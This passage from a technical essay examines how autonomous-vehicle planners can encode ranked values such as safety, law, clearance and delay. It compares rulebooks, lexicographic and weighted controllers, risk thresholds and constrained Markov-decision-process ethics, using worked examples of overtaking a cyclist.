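Not being blocked ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them but are not ranked against each other. Every other trajectory beats a because a does not get past the obstacle, and c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise the same. But b is incomparable with both c and d, because it does better on lane keeping and worse on clearance, and path length ranks too low to decide between them.

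Censi and colleagues consider this gap a strength of the method, because a specification should leave the implementation free wherever the people writing it have no preference. Anyone who does have one can add the missing priority. Ranking lane keeping above clearance gives the order b, c, d, a from best to worst, while the reverse ranking gives c, d, b, a. The nuTonomy team tried both in the planner of its research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, and crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance did.

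### Filling in a rulebook

In the paper, a refinement adds a priority between unranked rules, merges two rules of equal rank into one, or adds a new rule below all the others. The refinement theorem guarantees that if x was strictly better than y before any of these changes, it still is afterwards. A refinement can settle pairs that were incomparable, and a new lowest rule can also break ties.

This would let a regulator publish a short rulebook and leave manufacturers to extend it without overturning anything in it. However, a new rule at the top or in the middle can reverse an existing preference, and a new rule placed beside an existing one, without being ranked against it, can make two previously ranked options incomparable. A country that wanted to insert a rule about horses halfway up would have to check the consequences again. The theorem also doesn't restrict how manufacturers rank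 options that the original rulebook leaves unranked. A faithful refinement could favor either way of passing the obstacle, so two cars could comply with the same rulebook and still pass a parked van in opposite ways.

Merging rules into a single score brings weights back. The merged score must rise whenever either original score rises, and a weighted sum with positive weights meets this condition. Using the larger of two harms as the score fails it, because (1, 3) and (2, 3) would tie although the first is plainly better. The equality term in the Munich planner can also fail the condition, because of the levelling-down problem. In another nuTonomy experiment, the team merged a rule against changing lanes too close to a junction with a rule against sharp turning, and the planned path changed with the weight. A rulebook therefore confines weighing to rules of equal rank, which the designers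 have at least said they consider equally important.

Censi and colleagues warn that their examples are "illustrative of the philosophy but not the precise specification we use". The production code had about 15 rules, and they estimate that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ordered groups. They also describe developers resolving the remaining ambiguities to produce a total order before the planner uses it, so the car on the road uses a complete ranking even though the published specification may leave some values unranked.

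### The overtaking example, ranked

Applied to the overtaking example, three rankings give three different manoeuvres.

| Ranking | Scores that decide | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| People outside first | 1 point, against 2 and 6 | Wide pass |
| Occupants first | 1 point, against 2.5 and 3 | Narrow pass |
| Law first, then people outside | 0 seconds over the line for two manoeuvres, then 2 points against 6 | Follow |

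Four values can be ranked in 24 ways. Sixteen of these rankings select the narrow pass, six select the wide pass and two select following. In eighteen of the 24, the top value alone determines the choice, because no two manoeuvres have the same score on either kind of harm or on delay. Only the law column contains a tie, so lower-ranked values affect the choice only when the law comes first.

Suppose the designers refuse to rank harm to the cyclist against harm to the passengers, and put both at the top with the law and delay below. Any two of the three manoeuvres are then incomparable, because each is better on one harm and worse on the other. The law and delay cannot settle the choice, because a gain on a lower rule never makes up for a loss on a higher one. If the law goes above the two harms, the wide pass ranks below the other two manoeuvres, but following and the narrow pass remain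 incomparable.

Something else must then determine the choice, and if nobody has decided what, the result may depend on the order in which the software lists the candidates. The rulebook treats choices that don't matter the same way as choices people could not agree on. That is harmless when only the exact length of a detour is at stake, but choosing the narrow pass over the wide one means 6 points of harm to the cyclist instead of 1.

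A designer can break the deadlock by ranking the two harms or by weighting them equally and merging them. Ranking selects the wide pass or the narrow pass, depending on which harm is ranked first. Merging selects the wide pass, because the merged harm is 4.5 for following, 7 for the narrow pass and 4 for the wide pass.

Wongpiromsarn (2026) points out in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that any rulebook can be completed into a single ranking without contradicting its original preferences, and that whatever is optimal under the completed ranking was optimal before. The reverse does not hold, because no option beats following while the two harms are unranked, but neither way of ranking them selects it. Merging the harms can select it. Adding their cubes meets the condition for merging and gives 23.6 for following, 28 for the wide pass and 217 for the narrow pass. Following would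 still have the lowest total, about 27.7, if its occupant harm were 2.7 points, a level at which no weighted sum would select it. But choosing cubes over squares is a judgement about harm that is just as hard to defend as a weight.

### What strict priority gives up

The nuTonomy team's crash experiment illustrates the infinite exchange rate in a strict order. The team made the planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. With a single rule on impact speed, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When the rules ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed. Under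 that order, no reduction in impact speed could have justified a crash for which the car was to blame.

Measurement error makes this worse. If the true harm to people outside differs by 0.1 points between two passes, and the planner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the more harmful pass will look less harmful in about 41% of planning cycles. A weighted sum is subject to the same error, but an error of that size can change the choice only between options whose totals are already close, so little is lost by the sum's own standard. A strict ranking ignores how the two passes compare on everything else, so the error could lead it to choose a pass that puts the occupants at far more risk or makes them half an hour late.

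Strict priority works best when trajectories often score exactly zero on the highest-ranked rules. For example, most trajectories spend no time over a solid line, so the planner can compare them on the next rule. Expected harm is almost never exactly zero or exactly equal for two trajectories, so if it is ranked first without modification, the rules below it will almost never affect the choice.

An obvious repair is to ignore small differences. Suppose the designer tells the planner to treat two options as equal on harm to people outside if they differ by less than one point, and then to take the quicker one. Consider three versions of a pass:

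| Pass | Harm to people outside | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap | 1.0 | 30 |
| Medium gap | 1.6 | 20 |
| Small gap | 2.2 | 10 |

The medium gap beats the large one because it is quicker and a difference of 0.6 points is too small to count. The small gap beats the medium one for the same reason. But the large gap beats the small one, because a difference of 1.2 points does count. The preferences form a cycle, so no option is best. A planner that compares two gaps and then compares the winner with the third will choose the small gap if it starts with large and medium, the large gap if it starts with medium and small, and the medium gap if it starts with large and small.

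Comparing every option with the best one available avoids the cycle, but losing an option the car was not going to use can then change its choice. The large gap is best on harm and the medium gap is within a point of it, so the car takes the medium gap because it is quicker. If an oncoming lorry rules out the large gap, the medium gap becomes the best on harm. The small gap is within a point of that and quicker, so the car takes it and moves closer to the cyclist.

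Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, compare pairs of outcomes using a proportional tolerance. With a tolerance of a factor of two, their example counts an outcome with scores of 1.9, 2 and 2 as at least as good as one with scores of 1, 1 and 1, although it is worse on every rule. They use the tolerance to shorten a list of candidate routes, since the number of optimal routes can grow exponentially with the size of the road network. Such a loose comparison is acceptable for making a shortlist, but not for the final choice of a manoeuvre.

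### Thresholds and uncertain outcomes

A fixed threshold does not have this problem, because it gives each trajectory a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives. This is the basis of Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks, which also deal with a gap in the original scheme. A rulebook compares completed outcomes, but a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule r a risk measure ρ, which turns the possible scores of a trajectory τ into one number, and an acceptable level γ. The new score is whatever exceeds that level:

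r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0)

Here r_τ is the uncertain violation score from driving τ. The risk measure can be the average score or the worst possible one. It can also be a *value at risk*, the level that the score stays at or below with a stated probability such as 99.9%, or a *conditional value at risk*, roughly the average of the scores beyond that level. Different rules can use different measures.

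With a threshold of 2 points, the large and medium gaps both score zero and the small gap scores 0.2. The medium gap is chosen because it causes less delay than the large one, and there is no cycle.

In Wongpiromsarn's worked example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding collisions with them ranks first, followed by lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. The collision score is the square of the impact speed. In the model, if the car slows down, some pedestrians step out because they think it is giving way.

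| Trajectory | Chance of a collision | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going, one metre further out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely but less severe, so keeping going is better on average and slowing gently is better in the worst case. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going, because that trajectory breaks no other rule. If the designer accepts less than that, the car moves over if a one-metre deviation is within the lane-keeping threshold, and otherwise brakes hard. If the designer uses the worst-case measure, a collision threshold between 175 and 225, and a strict lane rule, the car slows gently. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every choice of measure and threshold.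 The ranking of the values is the same in all these cases, so a regulator who fixed only the ranking would leave much of the car's behavior undecided.

Wongpiromsarn proves that the new scores form an ordinary rulebook, which again rules out cycles. If any trajectories are within the threshold on every rule, including comfort, then exactly those trajectories are optimal. If a rejected trajectory has a lower risk score on some rule than the chosen one, then in at least one scenario that could occur, the chosen one must do better on a rule that does not rank below that rule. The developer can therefore name a rule that counts in favor of the choice. These proofs establish consistency, and they would hold even if the probabilities were wrong or the thresholds allowed too much risk.

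Thresholds, like weights, also make the car's choice sensitive to small changes in a number. If the car in the overtaking example ranks people outside first, with an acceptable level of 2 points, following and the wide pass both score zero and the next value decides. The car follows if that value is the law or the occupants, and takes the wide pass if it is delay. If the level is lowered to 1.9, the wide pass wins whatever value comes next. Harm below the threshold also counts for nothing, so a car with delay as its second value would expose a cyclist to 1.9 points of harm rather than 0.5 to save one second. Still, it is easier to debate how much risk to a cyclist is acceptable than how many seconds a point of harm is worth. Wongpiromsarn has since built a solver that uses the same thresholds.

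### Comparing an order with human judgement

None of this shows which order people would want, but *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. Its benchmark has 19 rules, each with a violation score. Because there are more than 10³⁵ ways to order them, it sorts the rules into seven groups and orders the groups. From highest to lowest priority, the groups are safety-critical rules (such as avoiding collisions), road compliance, rules that make traffic safer and smoother, social interpretability (driving predictably), precautionary measures, progress, and passenger comfort. Users can change the order, for example to put progress above road compliance for an ambulance.

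The benchmark has 200 common traffic situations, which an algorithm selected to cover almost 5,000 combinations of manoeuvres and positions, and 27 near-accidents from collision reports that companies filed in California. A language model drafted the simulation code for the near-accidents, and people corrected it. Chang and colleagues tested two simple driving programs, one that follows a given path and one that learned by trial and error, on 30 variations of each situation. The programs broke at least one rule in 76.6% to 99.3% of runs, depending on the program and the type of situation. These are not crash rates, because breaking a comfort rule also counts.

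Chang and colleagues score a run by giving each broken rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and adding up the weights. One broken rule always outweighs all the rules below it combined, so the weighted sum reproduces the ranking. This works because the score records only whether the car broke each rule. A car that touches the lane boundary for an instant therefore scores the same as one that stays over it for a minute.

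Chang and colleagues also compared their order with the Reasonable Crowd dataset, which records people's preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic scenes. The order agreed with the crowd's overall preference on 80.9% of the pairs. A random forest, a machine-learning method trained on such judgements, reached 82.3%, and the median participant agreed with the crowd about 84% of the time. This is a good result for an order that its designers wrote without the dataset.

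The team then adjusted the order separately for each scene. Its algorithm tries swapping every pair of groups, keeps the swap that raises agreement the most and repeats until no swap helps, with the safety-critical rules fixed at the top. Agreement rose to 85.97%. An exhaustive search found no order of these groups that fits better, but the figure is little evidence of how well the adjusted orders would predict judgements in new scenes. In one scene, pedestrians walk close to the car. The default order made the car swerve away from them, but most people wanted it to hold its course, so the adjusted order puts predictability above clearance. Chang and colleagues suspect that people were reacting to who had caused the closeness. In that case the clearance rule itself needs rewriting, and changing its rank only hides the fault.

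The exact form of a rule also affected the results. When the team tested only whether the car's centre, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's preference changed on 69 pairs and agreement fell from about 81% to 79%.

In *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) question whether one rulebook can suit a whole range of scenarios, and the improvement from separate orders supports their doubt. They also note that Censi and colleagues don't explain how a car would select the right rulebook. They want developers to document the assumptions behind each hierarchy at design time. If the order changes with the situation, the software must first recognise the situation, and an error in doing so could put the wrong value first.

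A more basic gap for the overtaking example is that Chang and colleagues left progress and comfort out of the crowd comparison because of limitations in the dataset. They expect no loss from this, since both groups are at the bottom of their order. But many of the experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed cited time and comfort as reasons to pass the cyclist, even across a double line. The comparison could not test whether the public would also put progress below the law when behind a slow cyclist.

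## Can a controller follow a ranking in real time?

When a planner chooses from a list of candidate trajectories, following a ranking takes little computation, about as much as a weighted sum. The planner keeps only the candidates with the lowest score on the top rule, then repeats this with the next rule until one candidate is left or the rules run out.

Many controllers search a continuous range of options rather than a list. Model predictive control, for example, keeps replanning a short trajectory by searching over steering angles and accelerations. No computer can check every option in a continuous range, so the controller needs an optimiser, and most optimisers are designed for a single objective.

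### One value at a time

The exact method, called preemptive lexicographic optimisation, works down the ranking:

1. Find the lowest score that any trajectory u achieves on the top rule, r₁(u). Call it r₁*.
2. Find the lowest score on the second rule, r₂(u), using only trajectories with r₁(u) ≤ r₁*. Call it r₂*.
3. Find the lowest r₃(u), using only trajectories with r₁(u) ≤ r₁* and r₂(u) ≤ r₂*, and continue in the same way to the last rule.

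In the overtaking example, if the law ranks first and people outside the car second, the first step sets zero seconds over the line as a limit for the next step. This rules out the wide pass, so the second step selects following. In 2020, Wang, Huang and colleagues applied this kind of optimisation to moral choices in *Ethical Decision-Making Platform in Autonomous Vehicles with Lexicographic Optimization Based Model Predictive Controller*. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites that paper as an early use of ranked objectives in vehicles.

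Each step is a separate optimisation, and it is nonlinear because the car's path and its distance from other people are curved functions of the steering. A car that makes ten plans a second has 100 milliseconds for all the steps together. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 28 milliseconds for one optimisation of a three-second trajectory. Four of that length in a row would take 112 milliseconds in a typical scene. The paper adds that freezing each level disrupts the warm start, which saves time by starting the solver from its previous plan. Some robots do apply strict priorities a thousand times a second, but they solve a simpler kind of problem at each level.

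The frozen limits also cause trouble for a solver that needs some room inside them, because no trajectory scores below r₁*. An engineer can loosen the limit slightly, but every lower rule can then use up the slack.

A solver may also freeze a score that is not the best possible. Most nonlinear solvers improve a trajectory by small changes and stop at a stationary point, where no small change helps. In the overtaking example, with people outside the vehicle ranked first, a solver that starts from following has 2 points of harm. To reach the wide pass, with 1 point, it would have to move through trajectories like the narrow pass, with 6. It may stop at following and treat 2 as the best possible score. Penlington and colleagues call this myopia, because the solver ignores the lower rules while it works on the top one. Including delay, a lower rule, might have moved the solver past the narrow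 pass to the wide one.

### Weights set far apart

The usual shortcut is to return to a single sum, with weights so far apart that the higher-ranked value nearly always decides the choice. Suppose a point of harm has a weight of 1,000 and a second of delay has a weight of 1. A car behind the cyclist can pull out now or wait 11 seconds for a longer gap in the oncoming traffic. Waiting would lower the harm by 0.01 points. The car would wait if harm were ranked first, but under the sum it pulls out, because that adds 10 for harm and avoids 11 for delay.

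A weight above 1,100 would stop the controller from accepting the harm to save time in this case, but causing the same harm on another road might save 20 seconds, and no finite weight would prevent the trade in every case.

Many controllers square each violation before weighting it, which further reduces the penalty for small violations. If the harm starts at zero, a rise of 0.01 points now adds a penalty of 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1. To save 11 seconds, the car would allow up to 0.105 points of harm, compared with 0.011 under the unsquared penalty. A larger weight reduces the harm allowed but cannot eliminate it, because the curve of a square is flat at zero. Squaring penalizes further harm more heavily when the violation is already large. Raising the harm from 1 point to 1.01 adds a penalty of 20.1, about twice the unsquared amount.

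### The TORC controller

Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of whom work at Daimler Truck's subsidiary TORC Robotics, use squared penalties in a controller called W-SQP. It plans three seconds ahead in 30 steps, replans ten times a second, and sorts nine families of rules into four tiers.

| Tier | Rule families | Weight on the squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, road boundary | 100,000,000 |
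| Regulation | Speed limit, traffic lights, staying near the route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | Hard braking, sudden changes in acceleration, sideways acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | Distance from other vehicles (headway) | 1 |

Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. Collision avoidance is a soft constraint, so the solver can still return a trajectory when every option comes too close to something, but the car can in principle trade collision avoidance against other aims. Under the published weights, one time step at 3 metres per second over the speed limit adds the same penalty as one time step 9.5 centimetres beyond the road-edge limit.

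To keep the problem small, the controller uses one *slack* per tier at each step, a number that limits how far the car may break the rules in that tier. The worst violation sets the slack, and the car can then break the tier's other rules by up to the same amount without raising the penalty. If the car is 1 metre outside its permitted corridor around the route, it can also exceed the speed limit by 1 metre per second for the same penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers mix units, and suggest dividing each violation by its own threshold.

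They chose squared penalties because squaring gave the solver a smoother problem and made it fail less often over 28,131 solves. An unsquared penalty with a large enough weight satisfies a tier exactly whenever that is possible, so the team followed the ranking less strictly in order to get an answer in time.

### When time runs out

The team measured solve times on a single workstation, first without a time limit and then with one of 90 milliseconds.

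| Solve time in milliseconds | No limit | 90 ms limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 28.4 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 77.6 | 39.6 |
| 99th percentile | 1,080 | 96 |
| Maximum | 5,740 | 104 |

Without the limit, the slowest plan took almost six seconds to compute, so it was far out of date by the time it was ready. With the limit, the maximum still exceeds 100 milliseconds, because the solver checks the elapsed time only between rounds of calculation. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore don't claim that the controller always meets its deadline, and they haven't yet timed it on a computer built for a vehicle.

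About 12% of the solves reached the limit, and the controller then used the best trajectory found so far. An unfinished trajectory may not be physically possible. In a separate run with 1,102 such cases, the trajectory's next position was typically within a millimetre of where its controls would take the car, but in the worst case it was 15.5 metres away. The team fixed this by taking only the first steering and acceleration command and calculating where it would take a real car. The resulting motion is possible, but it may still not follow the ranking, because the solver stopped before it finished balancing the tiers.

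If the solver fails altogether, the controller brakes gently without using the ranking. Without the time limit, this happened in 163 solves, or about once every 17 seconds of driving on average. Gentle braking is a sensible default behind a cyclist, but halfway through the wide pass it keeps the occupants in the path of oncoming traffic for longer.

### Level with a human on average

Hajieghrary and colleagues compared W-SQP with a replay of the human driver's actions in 150 complex traffic scenes of about 19 seconds each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. They ran the scenes in a simulator in which other vehicles react and the controller knows everyone's exact position.

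On sixteen safety and traffic rules, W-SQP averaged 0.04 percentage points below the replay, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 below to 0.52 above. Two simpler planners were about two points below the replay. The tiers seem to explain part of this result. The shortfall grew to 0.91 points when the team gave all four tiers a weight of 10,000, and to 1.03 when the team gave them all the highest weight.

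Several losses don't show in the average. W-SQP scored 2.9 points lower than the replay on keeping off surfaces where a car should not drive, 2.3 lower on the speed limit and 2.1 lower on staying on the drivable surface. These losses occurred in the half of the scenes where it strayed furthest from the human's path. It scored 2.6 points higher on following distance and 1.9 higher on sideways clearance, although some of these gains may arise because a replayed car cannot react to anyone.

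Averaging across rules lets a better following distance make up for driving where a car should never go, which a ranking forbids. The team's own ranking puts three of the sixteen rules at the top: collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, passing distance for cyclists, and keeping out of bike lanes. The differences on those three rules add up to a 1.1-point lead for the human, mostly because of the bike lanes. The scores also count the time steps with a violation, so a slight breach weighs as much as a serious one.

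Hajieghrary and colleagues say that the weights do not impose a strict ranking and that the controller is not formally safe. On their evidence, the controller uses a weighted sum with well-chosen weights, and an engineer can see its violations of each rule separately.

### Relaxing the rules from the bottom

In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) first require the car to obey every rule. If that is impossible, their method relaxes the lowest-ranked class of rules and tries again. With three classes, it next relaxes the middle class alone, then the lowest two together, and relaxes the top class only if those attempts also fail.

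The method enforces each rule with a *control barrier function*. It defines a margin b, such as the gap to the cyclist minus the required gap, and demands that

ḃ + α(b) ≥ 0

Here ḃ is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is an increasing function that is zero when b is zero. If α(b) equals b per second, a car with 2 metres to spare may close in at up to 2 metres per second, a car with half a metre at up to half a metre per second, and a car at the limit not at all. A car that starts within the rule and always meets the condition never breaks the rule. Steering and braking affect speed before they affect distance, so for distances the method applies the same idea to several rates of change in turn.

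At each moment, the condition is linear in the controls, so the problem is a quadratic program, which is much easier to solve than W-SQP's. Xiao and colleagues say that each program usually takes less than 10 milliseconds in Matlab, a general-purpose mathematics package. But each round of relaxation needs a whole trajectory. Five seconds of driving in tenth-of-a-second steps takes 50 programs, which could add up to half a second per round. N classes can require 2ᴺ rounds, which is eight for three classes, 128 for the seven groups in Chang and colleagues' benchmark, and 4,096 for the dozen that Censi and colleagues expected for real traffic law. Running rounds in parallel would help with three classes but not much with a dozen.

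The guarantee holds only while every program along the way has a solution. Since each program sets the controls for a single moment, the car can steer into a position where no permitted control remains. The method then relaxes a rule that a trajectory planned further ahead might have kept. It also uses weights among the relaxed rules, with larger weights for higher classes. Xiao and colleagues demonstrate the method in case studies of several driving scenarios.

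### Weights that shrink during the search

*Lexicographic Descent* addresses the myopia of the exact method. Its solver starts with a weighted sum of all the rules and steadily shrinks the weights on the lower ones as it runs. Early on, the weight on delay can move the planned path out from behind the cyclist, before the top rule comes to dominate.

Penlington and colleagues prove that the search approaches a stationary point of the top rule, a guarantee no stronger than the exact method's. The proof doesn't establish which stationary point that is, or how well it does on the lower rules. The result depends heavily on how fast the weights shrink. In a toy problem with two rules, the search reached the true optimum from all 10,000 starting points when the weights shrank slowly, but from only 2.5% of them when the weights shrank fast.

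Shrinking the weights slowly conflicts with the deadline for planning in driving. The planner took 480 solver steps per plan, and the ratio between the weights of neighbouring rules grew as the eighth root of the number of steps. By the last step, avoiding collisions counted only about 2.2 times as much as staying on the correct side of the road, and about 22 times as much as keeping to the lane. Reaching a ratio of 1,000 between neighbouring rules, as in W-SQP, would take 10²⁴ steps, although the ratios are only roughly comparable because the two controllers score violations differently. The proof assumes that the search never ends, so it doesn't cover the fairly mild weighted sum that the car uses after 480 steps.

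Lexicographic Descent still tied with the exact method in 117 of 150 ordinary scenes from the Waymo dataset, and it had lower average violations on all five rules. The exact method's averages were higher because of a few bad failures, including two scenes in which it left the road and stopped. The two methods were also compared on 15 constructed versions of a scene in which a car cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. Lexicographic Descent moved into the free lane in 14 of them and had the better-ranked result in 13, while the exact method always stayed behind the jam.

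In one of the other two, the merging car pushed it onto the shoulder. Its average collision-rule violation over the 15 versions was nearly 70 times that of the exact method, and most of that average came from this one case. Someone who ranks collisions first might reasonably prefer the method that got stuck. Penlington and colleagues gave both methods the same number of solver steps but report no solve times, so the tests don't show whether either could run ten times a second.

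### A search that reports its own error

Wongpiromsarn's solver for risk-aware rulebooks, which treat any risk below a threshold as acceptable, comes closest to following a ranking in real time. It divides the range of possible trajectories into boxes and calculates the risk at the centre of each. It also needs a limit on how fast the risk can change between trajectories. If the risk at the centre is 5 and cannot differ by more than 1 anywhere in the box, every trajectory in the box has a risk of at least 4, so the solver can discard the box once it has found a trajectory with a risk of 3. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats the process.

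When time runs out for one rule, the solver moves to the next and keeps every trajectory that is no worse than the best it has found. It also reports a gap, the most by which that best trajectory could fall short of the optimum among the remaining trajectories. Satisfying a lower rule can therefore compromise a higher one by up to this gap, much as reducing delay can under a penalty weight, but here the engineer knows the limit. Wongpiromsarn proves that the reported gap is valid however little time the solver gets, and that under further assumptions it shrinks to zero as that time grows.

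The test simulated a merge onto a motorway, with collisions ranked first, then hard braking by the driver behind, then headway, then comfort. With a time limit of 50 milliseconds, the solver took 50.3 on average and found its final trajectory within the first 22. That time excludes about 370 risk calculations, each simulating how the surrounding drivers might respond. At even one millisecond each, they would add more than a third of a second. Wongpiromsarn says that a neural network would usually replace the simulation in practice, but the gap would then describe the network's estimate of the risk.

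Two features of the test weaken its support for the guarantee. The proof assumes the limits on how fast risks change are known, whereas the test estimated them from samples and added a safety factor. Also, the whole range of trajectories satisfied the collision rule at the first check, so the solver never had to give up anything else to avoid a crash.

### What the ranking loses on the way

Some of the loss occurs before any solver runs, when engineers turn rules into formulas it can handle. Hajieghrary and colleagues score driving on 25 rules, but 12 of them, including stopping at stop signs and giving way at crossings, have no formula of their own in the controller. Where the car still scored well on these, either the situation rarely arose or another rule happened to produce the right behaviour.

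The formulas also differ from the rules they represent. W-SQP's collision term requires 3 metres between the centres of two vehicles, but two 4.5-metre cars touch nose to tail when their centres are still 4.5 metres apart. Keeping the car further back depends largely on the headway term, which has the lowest weight of all. The controller therefore ranks following distance below comfort, the reverse of the team's published scoring order.

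The controller records how far it breaks each rule in every cycle. It relaxed the route rule in about 17% of steps, the road edge in 4.9%, collision clearance in 2.5% and the speed limit in 1.6%. It relaxed two safety rules more often than the speed limit, which ranks below them. This may not be a fault, since a speed limit is easy to keep in a crowded street, and the record is not enough to tell whether the car had a better option.

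After a drive, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose can take the trajectory the car followed, search for one that ranks higher, and fail the original if it finds any. The slow rounds of relaxation matter much less once the journey is over. The test would fail a car even if the alternative was only slightly better, so the researchers suggest adding a provisional pass that leads to a closer look.

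## Can a moral principle be kept as a constraint on the planner?

A constraint is easier for a controller to follow than a ranking of values. The planner discards every option that breaks the constraint and chooses among the rest by a single objective, such as travel time, so the solver doesn't have to work through the values in turn or approximate their order with weights. However, Censi and colleagues warned that the planner can be left with no options.

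Svegliato and colleagues have developed this idea in the most detail, in the general design behind the ethical module from their user study.

### A plan for every situation

The design uses a Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when chance partly determines the results. Each state describes a situation the car can be in, such as "behind the cyclist, oncoming lane clear", and in each state the car picks an action. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, which in driving can be minus the number of seconds the step takes. The probability of starting in state s is d(s). This model assumes that the car always knows its state, whereas Roff expected cars to need a more complex version in which part of the world is hidden.

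A solution is a policy π, which assigns an action to every state. Its value in a state is the total reward the car can expect from there on:

V^π(s) = Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) [R(s, π(s), s′) + γV^π(s′)]

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A planner that checks a whole policy can reject a manoeuvre before it starts, while an older kind of module called an *ethical governor* judges one action at a time. Suppose the rule allows at most three seconds over a solid line, and a wide pass around a cyclist takes four. A governor would let the car pull out, because the first second is within the limit, and would block the manoeuvre only after three seconds, when the car is beside the cyclist. A planner that checks the whole policy would reject the pass before the car moved out. Some recent work still adds enforcement while the system runs. *Runtime Enforcement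 for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a process that uses social, legal and ethical rules to steer a system back into acceptable regions of its state space.

### Separating the task from the principle

An ethically compliant system, as Svegliato and colleagues define it, has three parts. The decision-making model describes the task and contains no ethics. The ethical context holds the morally relevant information, such as which states are off limits. The moral principle ρ uses that context to classify each policy as moral or immoral. The planner then has to solve this problem:

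maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π) being true

The team solves the planning problem with a linear program, a standard method for optimising a sum under linear conditions. The unknowns are μ(s, a), the expected number of times the car takes action a in state s, discounted by γ. A moral principle adds conditions on these counts. The team uses simplified versions of three ethical theories and acknowledges that they lose many nuances.

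*Divine command theory* holds that an act is wrong if a divine entity forbids it. The paper represents this with a set F of forbidden states. A policy is moral if T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every forbidden state f, so the car must never take an action with any chance of leading to a forbidden state.

*Prima facie duties* can conflict, and none of them is absolute. Each duty δ has a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting it in state s. A policy is moral if its expected total penalty J^π, averaged over starting states, stays within a tolerance τ:

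Σ_s d(s) J^π(s) ≤ τ

*Virtue ethics* uses a virtuous person's conduct as the standard. The designer supplies trajectories from moral exemplars, and in every state the car must take an action that some exemplar took in that state.

The first encoding works in the paper because the forbidden states are speeds, which the car controls. It would be unusable if the forbidden state were a collision, since almost any driving near people carries some risk of one. For collisions, a designer would need a chance constraint, which caps the probability instead of requiring it to be zero. Wongpiromsarn points out that accepting a 0.1% chance of a collision in a risk-aware rulebook amounts to such a constraint.

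A less obvious weakness of the duties encoding is that it limits an average. Suppose a designer caps the average harm to people outside the car at 3 points in the overtaking example and asks for the least delay. The best policy makes the narrow pass 40% of the time and the wide pass 60%, with an average delay of 3.8 seconds. It satisfies the principle because the harm averages 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 points, but it exposes two cyclists in five to twice the cap. The paper's own results also include a random policy. With a tolerance of 9, the car chooses randomly between normal and high speed on the first road in light pedestrian traffic. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) excludes random policies partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision. A designer who agrees can apply the cap to each manoeuvre separately.

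### The price of morality

Following a principle usually makes the task take longer. Svegliato and colleagues call the loss the *price of morality*:

ψ = max over s of |V^ρ(s) − V*(s)|

Here V^ρ is the value of the best moral policy and V* the value of the best policy without the principle. The formula takes the largest loss over all states, so one rare state can determine the result.

The team measured how much value the plan loses under the moral constraint in a simulated city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. On each road, the car found heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2 and light traffic otherwise. It then chose to drive 10 mph below the limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. The table shows the loss on three trips, as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained plan.

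| Principle and setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command: no speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command: also no normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties: tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties: tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties: tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue: cautious driving | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
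| Virtue: cautious, and avoiding highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Without a moral constraint, the car speeds wherever it can, so much of the added travel time comes simply from keeping to the speed limit. The second divine command setting and the first virtue setting add the same amount of time because the fastest plan under either is to drive at the limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic. How the car drives depends on what a principle requires, and two very different moral theories can require the same thing.

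The last row doesn't fit the printed definition of the virtue principle. If the car may copy any exemplar, more exemplars can only give it more choice, so the loss in performance shouldn't rise. The experiment seems to have required the car both to be cautious and to avoid those places.

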